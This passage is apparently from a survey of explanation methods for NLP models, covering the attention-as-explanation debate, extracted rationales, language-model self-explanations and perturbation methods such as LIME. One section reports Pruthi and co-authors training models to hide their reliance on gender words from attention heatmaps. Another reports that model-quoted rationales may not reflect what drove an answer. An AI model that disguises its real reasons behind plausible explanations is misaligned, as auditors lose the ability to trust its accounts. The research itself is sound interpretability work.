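The debate of 2019 was mostly about models older than the transformer. A typical one had a recurrent encoder that read the text in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the hidden states and passed it to the output layer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the attention weights of such a model explain its predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

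To test the first premise, they compared the weights with gradients and with the change in the output after deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDb, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, τ for gradients was only 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the predicted class. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, except on one dataset of sentence pairs.

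Jain and Wallace admit that neither gradients nor deletion is the ground truth, and that nobody can say how high τ would have to be. They also concede that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary order lowers τ. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion. When they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word on its own, τ for gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. The low τ therefore seems to come largely from the recurrent encoder, which spreads information about one word over the hidden states of others.

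Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of which words the information in those states came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

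In Serrano and Smith's experiments, removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which supports attention as an explanation. But in 84 to 90 percent of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label their main model assigned. They suspect that many texts repeat the relevant clue, so any one sentence is enough to determine the label.

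They then removed weights from largest to smallest until the label changed. For comparison, they also removed weights in order of the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Even so, changing the label often took many removals. Some models averaged over hundreds of words, and the label changed only after many of the tiny weights had been removed.

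The two-token review shows how a token with a low weight can decide the label. If the full stop is removed, "awful" has a weight of 1, the log-odds fall to −3 and the label is still "negative". If "awful" is removed, the log-odds are +0.1 and the label flips. The gradient order correctly puts "awful" first because the gradient for a weight depends on the effect of the token's value, which is 30 times larger for "awful" than for the full stop.

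As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, the encoder made a large difference. In models without one, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, and it took far fewer removals to change the label. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, at least in text classification. Tasks with two texts may be different, since *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) cites work in which attention weights were essential to explaining models for such tasks.

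### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace tested their second premise by replacing the weights that trained models had computed. First they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times. In one negative film review with a predicted score of 0.01, shuffling typically changed the score by 0.006. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. In the same review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones "was", with practically the same output. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for that output. They found such alternatives for a large share of texts, but hospital notes that the model labelled as diabetic were an exception. A few words in these notes point strongly to diabetes, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

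In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) find the correlations convincing but reject this second argument for two reasons. First, a model computes attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, so no actual model had produced them. Second, Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. An average IMDb review in these data has 179 tokens, and many different weightings of 179 hidden states give the same single score.

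They added several tests of their own, starting with whether the models needed attention at all. They trained each model once with learned weights and once with equal weights for all words. F1 scores were as follows:

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
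| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts) | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention weights hardly helped on AG News, so it is unsurprising that other weights worked there too. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from the rest of their study because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence on those datasets, but the heatmaps would still be just as uninformative there.

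Next they trained a rival model that had to reproduce the original's predictions while its weights differed from the original's as much as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's alternatives, these weights came from one consistent set of parameters for all texts. They then took a simple classifier that processes each word without its neighbors, and imposed different weights on it. The F1 scores show how useful each set of weights was to a model that had no context to fall back on:

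| Weights in the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| from the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| from the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the rival's weights, it did worse than with uniform ones on SST and IMDb, but not on the anemia notes, where the data are imbalanced and a few words are decisive. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training produces meaningful weights.

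There is good evidence that these weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but the test does not show whether the recurrent model itself relied on those words. The rival model is also a problem for reading attention as a faithful explanation. Its F1 on IMDb was 0.905, as good as the original's, even though its built-in weights mark the wrong words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such models should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation of a prediction, but they still consider it a possible source of plausible explanations.

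Later accounts have not really settled the dispute. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* says that the outcome depends on how explanation is defined and on which test is used. Luo and colleagues report that Jacovi and Goldberg suggest checking attention case by case, by erasing the high-weight tokens and seeing whether the prediction changes. This seems sensible, but it adds computation, and the main attraction of attention weights is that they need no further computation.

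### Models trained to hide what they use

Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival model had to avoid the original's weights, wherever they were. Pruthi and co-authors instead chose the words that a model should appear to ignore. They added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ × ln(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the forbidden words get no attention and 0.69λ if they get half, and it grows without limit as m approaches 1.

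In the task with surgeons and physicians, the forbidden words were those that reveal gender. Most surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and co-authors removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians to encourage the models to use gender. A recurrent model was 96.4 percent accurate with the gender words in the text and 93.3 percent accurate without them. The manipulation reduced these words' share of its attention from 50.3 percent to 0.08 percent, and its accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent. BERT could be manipulated just as easily, even when the penalty applied to whichever head gave the forbidden words the most weight.

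The recurrent model could do this because its encoder carries information about "she" to neighboring words before the attention layer. In a related task, identifying a person's gender from a biography, Pruthi and co-authors set the weights of all gender words to zero after training, and the model still got over 99 percent of cases right. A simpler model without an encoder fell to about 50 percent. Before that, it had kept its accuracy by giving the gender words longer vectors that made up for their tiny weights, the same arithmetic as in the "awful" example but produced on purpose.

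The manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy. In one task, the models judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence. When attention to the review was forbidden, the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 percent, while BERT's fell only slightly.

Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes in 66 percent of cases with the original weights and in none with the manipulated weights. They also rated how well the highlights captured the factors behind the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The original weights averaged 3.00. The manipulated weights averaged 2.67, as they had moved to words like "medicine", which looked like good reasons. Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored 1.00 because they usually fell on a single uninformative word.

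The study used only three people and did not establish which individual predictions depended on gender, so the 66 percent is not a success rate. The deception also required a deliberate penalty that ordinary training lacks. But an auditor often cannot know how a model was trained, and in that case a low weight on "she" is no evidence that the model ignored the word.

### Adding the values back in

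Several corrections keep the attention weights but add some of the information they leave out. Kobayashi and co-authors multiply each weight by the length, or norm, of the vector it applies to. In the two-token example, this would give 0.08 for the full stop and 0.6 for "awful", which ranks them correctly. However, a norm is never negative, so it cannot show that "awful" lowered the score.

Kobayashi and co-authors applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work by Clark and co-authors had found that BERT gives very large weights to periods, commas and the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and co-authors saw the same large weights, but the vectors being weighted were short and the contributions generally small. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. A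 likely reason is that softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1, even when no token contains useful information. Placing weight on a separator with a short vector then adds almost nothing to the output. BERT's vectors are also shorter for frequent words, while its weights are almost unrelated to word frequency.

Huang and Chan add the direction of the effect. Their method for generative models, Grad-ELLM, multiplies the weight by the value and by the gradient of the predicted token's logit, then sets negative results to zero. For the label "negative" in the example, "awful" would keep its 0.6 and the full stop would get zero. They use the raw query-key scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, instead of the softmax weights, because softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on a few tokens. Because Grad-ELLM needs gradients, it is a hybrid of attention and attribution, as is relevance propagation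 through attention layers.

### Following the weights through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema address the mixing of tokens in deeper layers with a method called attention rollout. Each transformer layer adds its result to the representation it started from, so a position keeps part of its own content. Rollout assumes that this part is one half. It averages a layer's matrix of attention weights, W, with the identity matrix, I, and multiplies the results for all layers:

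A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = A (top layer) × … × A (first layer)

The multiplication takes the product of the shares along each path from a position at the top to a token at the bottom, then adds up these products, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows for a small case. For example, in a two-layer model given "not bad", the position of "not" in the second layer might give weight 0.4 to itself and 0.6 to "bad", which the averaging turns into 0.7 and 0.3. After the first layer, with the same correction, the position of "not" might consist of 0.6 "not" and 0.4 "bad", and the position of "bad" of 0.3 "not" and 0.7 "bad". The share of "not" is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51 and the share of "bad" is 0.49, whereas the raw weights of the second layer favored "bad" by 0.6 to 0.4.

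A variant called attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each token to the top layer. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each token. In the top layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer already had a correlation of 0.69, so reading the weights there instead of in the top layer would remove much of the problem.

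Rollout helped little on a sentiment classifier, a smaller version of BERT. The top-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema also warn against using rollout or flow unchanged on generative models. In these models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first tokens collect weight from every position and look important regardless of what they are.

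Researchers still use attention rollout, though its limits are known. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a summary only of how tokens exchange information through attention, because the matrices leave out the normalization and the further nonlinear processing in each layer. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so a separator token that receives a large weight counts in full at every layer even if it contributes nothing.

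### Learning which heads to trust

For large language models, a more recent approach is to find out by experiment which heads are informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the example of a model that answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the distances of the kicks, while others favored unrelated parts of the report. Their method, AT2, gives every head h a coefficient θₕ and scores a piece of the input by

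score = Σ θₕ × (weight that head h gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the reply)

To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 texts and made 32 altered versions of each, leaving out each token with a probability of one half. They measured the probability of the original reply given each version, and fitted the coefficients so that the scores predicted how that probability changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the language model, but it only has to be done once. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single run.

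AT2 did about as well as methods that make dozens of altered versions of every new text, and better than plain gradients. Averaging the heads without coefficients worked poorly for one model, Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned on a general dataset also worked well on specific tasks. Cohen-Wang and co-authors also used the scores to discard unimportant passages before the model answered a question, which improved the answers.

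AT2 is probably the best case for attention as a signal in current models, but the weights no longer explain anything by themselves. They help predict, with little compute, the effect of perturbing the input. Both AT2's training and its evaluation use deletions, so it inherits the weaknesses of deletion tests, and Cohen-Wang and co-authors claim faithfulness only to the effects of removing text. AT2 also adds up the scores for several pieces of text, which cannot capture an interaction like the one in "not bad".

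*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image, using the weights of 1,152 attention heads to predict the effect of removing a region. Its training data include only cases where the model answered correctly, so it is uncertain whether the predictions are accurate for wrong answers, which users may most want explained.

### Scattered words and separators

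Even faithful weights can be hard to read. Luo and colleagues observe that work on attention has largely neglected readability, and that the high-weight tokens are often scattered words that a non-expert may struggle to understand. Systems that extract rationales can be trained to prefer whole phrases, but nothing in the attention mechanism favors neighboring words. Luo and colleagues think attention works better on images, where the highlighted pixels usually form a connected region that a viewer recognizes at once.

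Separators and punctuation marks are another problem for heatmaps. Leaving them out and rescaling the remaining weights can mislead the reader. Suppose the separator has a weight of 0.90, "awful" has 0.06 and "the" has 0.04. Without the separator, "awful" and "the" rise to 0.6 and 0.4, so both words appear strongly shaded even though the head gave them almost no weight.

Attention weights also have no sign, so the shading cannot show whether a dark word raised or lowered the score.

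## Extracted rationales

An extracted rationale is a piece of the input text, so it can avoid two weaknesses of attention heatmaps. A system can learn to select whole phrases rather than scattered words, and it can extract them before a network mixes the words together. If the component that makes the prediction receives only the extract, the other words cannot reach it, which is why researchers have called such rationales "faithful by construction".

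The word "rationale" also refers to free-text explanations. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, call the two kinds extractive and abstractive. A free-text rationale for a film review might mention a clever plot even if the review contains neither word, whereas an extracted one can only use words from the review. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue against the term "rationale" because it suggests human intentions, and prefer "highlights".

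### A selector and a predictor

Lei and co-authors built their system from two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole text and keeps or drops each word, producing a binary mask in which zₜ is 1 if word t is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The predictor receives only the kept words and computes the output. Lei and co-authors tested the system on beer reviews with separate star ratings for look, smell and palate. For a review that gave five stars for look, a good extract would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

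The training data did not show which words to keep. The two networks learned together by minimizing a cost:

cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × (z₁ + … + zₙ) + λ₂ × (|z₂ − z₁| + … + |zₙ − zₙ₋₁|)

The first term is small if the kept words are enough for a good prediction. The second grows with the number of kept words, and the third with the number of switches between keeping and dropping. Keeping two neighboring words in the middle of a text requires two switches, while keeping two separate words requires four, so training pushes the selector toward phrases.

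The toy model can serve as the predictor. Suppose that the correct output for "not bad" is 1, that each kept word costs 0.05 and that switches are free:

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" | Squared error | Cost with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "not" | 0.269 | 0.534 | 0.584 |
| "bad" | 0.119 | 0.776 | 0.826 |
| both | 0.731 | 0.072 | 0.172 |

Only the pair preserves the label "positive", and it has the lowest total penalty. But if the penalty per word were above about 0.089, keeping no words would give a lower total.

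The cost has no useful gradient with respect to the mask, because a word is either in or out. A text of n words also has 2ⁿ possible masks, too many to try. Lei and co-authors therefore let the selector give each word a probability of being kept, sampled a few masks, and estimated the gradient with REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning:

gradient ≈ average over the sampled masks of [cost × gradient of ln(probability of the mask)]

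Stepping against this gradient makes high-loss masks less likely and low-loss masks more likely. The estimate is noisy because it rests on few samples, and the result can depend on the starting point. In the toy example, a selector that starts by keeping each word with probability 0.5 moves, on average, towards the pair. If it starts at 0.25, it rarely samples both words, and since one word alone is worse than none, it moves towards the empty extract.

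People had marked which sentences in about 1,000 of the beer reviews concerned each aspect. For look, 96.3 percent of the words the system selected came from the right sentences, compared with 80.6 percent of the words an attention model weighted most heavily. For palate, the figures were 80.2 and 65.3 percent. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the system performed about as well as it did with the full text, in most cases using at most 30 percent of it. These results support the plausibility of the extracts, since a word from the right sentence is a sensible choice, but they do not test faithfulness. Lei and colleagues also assume that a short extract is interpretable. A later human study of rationale length examined this assumption.

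### A mask with a gradient

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with a number that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also lie in between. For each word, the selector computes two positive numbers, a and b, and the mask value follows in four steps:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
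2. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the range slightly, for example with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
4. Set z to 0 if t is below 0, to 1 if t is above 1, and otherwise to t.

With a and b both at 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives a mask value z of 0, a draw of 0.5 gives 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives 1. Over many draws, z is exactly 0 about 16 percent of the time and exactly 1 about 21 percent of the time. All the randomness comes from u. For a given u, z is a function of a and b, so the selector can be trained with ordinary gradients, without REINFORCE.

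The same formulas give the expected number of kept words, so a researcher can set a target, such as 10 percent of the text, and let training adjust the length penalty to meet it. On the beer reviews, 98.1 percent of the words selected for look and 89.8 percent of those selected for palate came from the right sentences. A reimplementation of the older system reached 94.8 and 80.5 percent with equally long extracts.

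A drawback is that the mask is no longer strictly binary. If a value between 0 and 1 is the most likely one, the predictor receives the word's embedding multiplied by that fraction. A reader who sees only marked and unmarked words would not know this.

### Cutting a rationale from importance scores

Training both networks at once remained fragile. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, retrained one version of Lei and co-authors' system on short film-review sentences with five sets of random starting numbers, and its F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Both this system and the one with the differentiable mask tended to keep either the whole text or nothing. Their own pipeline, FRESH, trains the parts one after the other:

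1. Train a classifier on full texts and use any method, such as attention or gradients, to give each token an importance score.
2. Keep the tokens with the highest scores, or the unbroken passage with the highest total.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever receives these extracts.

The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the extract explains the output of the second. Attention weights that misrepresent one model can therefore still supply an exact record of what another model received. Jain and co-authors compared the systems at fixed lengths. These are the F1 scores of the best variant of each:

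| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | REINFORCE | Differentiable mask | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AG News (news articles) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Movies (whole film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

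FRESH loses almost nothing on whole film reviews, but on SST the score drops from 0.90 to 0.81. An SST sentence has 17 words on average, so a fifth of it is only three or four words.

Long reviews are repetitive, so many different extracts are enough to label them correctly. In a study by Jain and co-authors, people who labelled film reviews from extracts alone were right in 92 percent of cases with unbroken passages from FRESH and in 84 percent with passages chosen at random. An extract can therefore be enough to give the right label even if the model did not base its label on it.

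### Rationales for a model that already exists

FRESH replaces the original classifier, so it does not help someone who wants to understand a model already in use. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, keep the original model. For each text, they try several scoring methods, several lengths, and both scattered words and unbroken passages, then choose the extract whose removal changes the output most. On all four of their datasets, choosing the scoring method separately for each text gave extracts with higher comprehensiveness than using any single method throughout. This is to be expected, because their selection rule closely resembles the measure.

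*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) explains why the selector and predictor design does not carry over to generative models. Each new token needs its own rationale, but the model reuses its representation of a word in every later prediction, so words hidden from one prediction can still affect it through the representations of other words. Avoiding this would require far too much computation. The paper instead defines the rationale as the smallest part of the preceding text from which the model would still predict the same token. When GPT-2 predicted "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court ruling, "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" were enough.

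They search for this set greedily, starting with no words and repeatedly adding the word that most raises the probability of the original output. Before searching, they fine-tune the model on texts with random words missing, much as Hase and co-authors did for classifiers, because the original GPT-2 behaves strangely on fragments.

Negation can make the greedy search select more words than it needs. Suppose the toy model receives "the film was not bad" and the first three words have no effect. Adding "not" or "bad" alone to an empty text lowers the probability of "positive", so the search adds "the", "film" and "was" first. It stops only when it has all five words, although "not" and "bad" together would be enough.

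### What the guarantee covers

Words outside the extract can affect the selector, which reads the whole text, but not the predictor. Jain and co-authors acknowledge that FRESH cannot show why it selected a particular rationale or how the classifier uses it.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the problem with an invented review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews. It may infer a negative label from that word, then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs the same label. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the output, yet the user sees only "disappointed". The extract accurately shows what the predictor received but misrepresents why the system labelled the review negative.

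*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient with chest pain, whose level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, indicates whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting survival. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which of the two to pass on without passing on the level itself. The paper proves that under a length penalty, the best solution for a jointly trained system leaves out features of this kind. The omission therefore follows from the training objective and not only from poor training.

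*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) still credits the design with guaranteeing that unselected input does not contribute to the prediction. This is true of the predictor but not of the whole system.

### Codes between the selector and the predictor

A selector and predictor trained together can also develop a code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) describes a selector that keeps only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. The predictor can then infer the label from the word's position, whatever the word is. The extract is short, unbroken and sufficient for a correct prediction, but it doesn't explain why the text has that label. Researchers call this outcome degeneration.

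The length penalty encourages such codes. In ordinary English, both words of "not bad" are needed to convey its label. But a predictor that learns together with the selector can give words other meanings. The selector could keep only "not" in positive texts and only "bad" in negative ones, and the predictor would learn from that one word that "not" means "positive". Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the full input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution never keeps more than one feature. They also show a system that recognizes handwritten digits with 96 percent accuracy from a single pixel per image.

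Codes also occur with text. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), most training runs degenerated, and the selector eventually kept the first sentence for one label and any later sentence for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a system's output from the mask, without any words. On AG News, where chance is 25 percent, it was right 41.4 percent of the time for the REINFORCE system, 42.4 percent for the differentiable mask and 35.4 percent for FRESH. They also found that counts of punctuation marks and capital letters predicted the output better when taken from the extracts than from the full texts.

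Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this does not prove the predictors used such signals. The clues for different labels may tend to occur in different places. FRESH is less exposed to codes than the other two because its first classifier never adapts to the second. Codes can still arise, since the first classifier's scores depend on the label it predicts, and the second can learn any pattern this leaves in the extracts.

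### Remedies and their costs

Yu and co-authors add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector dropped. The selector's cost becomes

cost = L + λ × max(L − Lᶜ + h, 0) + penalties for length and breaks

L is the predictor's error, Lᶜ is the complement predictor's error and h is the margin by which Lᶜ should exceed L. If the selected words are only a code for the label, the real clues remain among the dropped words, so Lᶜ is small and the penalty rises. In one negative beer review, the older system kept "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two instances of "no". With the complement predictor and a selector that first guesses the label, the extract included "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

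Yu and co-authors prove that a selection meeting all their conditions minimizes this objective, but they don't prove that training will find such a selection. The remedy also requires all the clues to fit within the length limit, which is difficult in a repetitive review. Nor does it prevent a selector from keeping the real clues and adding a code to them.

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes two other remedies that give the predictor information from the full text during training. One of them, FR, makes the selector and the predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into representations. In Liu and co-authors' tests on the appearance of beers, with about 20 percent of the text kept, FR was 87.7 percent accurate, compared with 86.3 percent for the basic system. Its extracts also overlapped more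 with the human markings (F1 of 80.2 versus 72.1, out of 100).

Jethani and co-authors separate the two networks more strictly. They first train the predictor on random subsets of the input and only then train the selector. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so a code would be useless. The predictor also cannot infer the troponin level from the choice of test, so training favors a selector that includes the level. However, the predictor has to handle every possible subset. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) recommends separate training for the same reason, but warns that the selector may still give unfaithful explanations for inputs unlike its training data.

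Jacovi and Goldberg reverse the order. Their predictor first labels the full text. The selector then picks an extract, which the system accepts only if the predictor gives it the same label. In the toy model, only "not bad" would pass. Because the prediction is made before the extract is chosen, the selector has no reason to use a code, and accuracy is the same as without explanations. The method no longer guarantees that the other words played no part, only that the marked words support the output. Unlike the original guarantee, this weaker one applies to the whole system. The predictor must also label fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg include randomly masked texts in its training.

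### False correlations from clean data

Liu and co-authors show how a code can start by accident, even if the data contain no misleading patterns. Suppose that 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a period. Early in training, a selector might happen to keep the period in 80 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones. Of the 100 extracts with a period, 80 are positive, although periods are equally common in both kinds of review. The predictor learns that a period means "positive", which rewards the selector for choosing periods even more consistently. In one real example, which they say they picked by hand, the entire rationale for a positive rating was a period.

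In a further experiment, Liu and co-authors trained a selector only to keep about 10 percent of each beer review, regardless of the label. A new predictor trained on these extracts reached about 95 percent accuracy in training. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same extracts, so Liu and co-authors conclude that the extracts contain little information about sentiment. The 58 percent probably understates this information, because that predictor had never trained on fragments. The 95 percent did not carry over to new reviews, so the new predictor may partly have memorized its training texts. The experiment still shows that high accuracy in training is no evidence of a meaningful rationale.

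Their remedy is a third network, the attacker, which picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats periods as positive, the attacker can pick a period from a negative review. The predictor then learns to give such extracts a probability of 0.5. If the predictor relies on real praise instead, the attacker finds little praise to pick in negative reviews. When a review contains both praise and criticism, the attacker may pick genuine clues, which makes the predictor less confident about them. Liu and co-authors calculate that the predictor's confidence in a genuine clue should still be at least 0.75.

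In nine tests on beer reviews, the remedy never reduced accuracy and always increased overlap with human markings, by up to 9 points of F1. On the service aspect of hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 97.5 to 97.0 percent, while F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1. These results each come from a single training run, and overlap measures plausibility. The attacker's success rate is better evidence against codes, since it fell to about 50 percent, close to chance, when the predictor trained against the attacker.

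### Language models that quote their reasons

Users of a large language model can skip the selector and ask the model which words decided its answer. The reply looks like an extracted rationale, but the model had the full text when it answered, so the design does not ensure that the quoted words decided the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model produces such explanations by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how it reached those answers. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

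Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested one-word rationales. They asked two Tulu 2 models, based on Meta's Llama 2, for the sentiment of a tweet and the word in it that mattered most. Then they replaced that word with a redaction marker and asked for the sentiment again. The answer changed in 12.4 percent of cases for the smaller model and 13.4 percent for the larger one.

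These figures are low partly because often no single word could have changed the answer. When Doi and co-authors tried redacting every word in turn, the most influential one changed the answer in only 34.2 and 30.4 percent of cases. The smaller model's own choices therefore changed the answer a little over a third as often as the best choice, and the larger model's somewhat under half as often.

Doi and co-authors then fine-tuned the models to name the word that this search had found. On new tweets, the share of changed answers rose from 12.0 to 30.0 percent for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 25.5 percent for the larger one. The share also rose for quotations of several words, but on news topics it fell from 24.8 to 19.9 percent for the smaller model. Since both the training and the test redact words, the results show that a model can learn to predict the effects of redaction, but not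 that it has gained insight into its own processing.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer evidence is more favorable, though it mostly concerns other forms of self-explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87, and their edits overlapped more with the words people had marked. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the tested models' explanations improved predictions of their behavior by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In that study, size helped among smaller models, but there was no clear trend among proprietary ones.

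*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) comes closer to testing quotations, since it compares the input features that models cite with the features that affect their decisions. When models recommended financial advisors to clients, the correlation between how often they cited a feature and how necessary it was to the decision was 0.903. When they screened prompts for risks, the correlation was only 0.690 for necessity and 0.500 for sufficiency. These figures are averages for each feature, so even a high correlation does not guarantee that a single explanation is right.

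Redaction tests can also wrongly fail a quotation, since a word can matter without being necessary. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) considers a similar case, in which a system denies a request for several independent reasons. So the 12.4 percent in Doi and co-authors' test does not mean the other 87.6 percent of quotations were wrong.

A quotation may also mislead readers about where an answer came from. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that highlights do not always show whether a model used the supplied text or its memory. A model that answered from memory may still quote a sentence that agrees with its answer.

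## Input perturbation

Input perturbation tests whether a model used part of its input by changing the text, running the model again and comparing the outputs. This is a more direct check than looking at which sentences the model quotes, since it may quote a sentence it didn't use. Perturbation needs no access to the inside of the model, and its simplest scores are easy to understand because each one shows how the output changes when a word is removed. The methods differ in which words they remove together and in how they turn the new outputs into an explanation.

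### Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out deletion removes each word in turn:

score of word i = f(full text) − f(text without word i)

Here f is the output being explained, such as the log-odds of a label. A positive score means the word raised f. Scoring a text of m words takes m + 1 runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each deletion. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) is an early paper on this method.

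On the toy model's log-odds scale, "not" scores 3 and "bad" scores 2. Their sum of 5 exceeds the actual total of 1 because both scores include the bonus of 4 that the model adds when the two words occur together.

The method can also understate the importance of two words when either is enough for the prediction. If a review contains "awful" and "dreadful", and either word alone gives "negative" a score of 1, each word gets an importance of 0 because the other keeps the score at 1.

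### Fitting a linear model to many deletions

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes several words at once:

1. Delete a random selection of words from the text, and repeat this many times. Each altered version is a list z of ones and zeros that records which words remain.
2. Run the model on every version to get f(z).
3. Give each version a weight π(z), which is larger the closer the version is to the original.
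4. Fit a linear model g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₘzₘ that minimizes the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with at most K words allowed a coefficient other than zero.

The coefficients β₁ to βₘ are the importance scores. LIME first selects K words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits the linear model again with only those words. The limit of K words keeps the explanation short enough to read.

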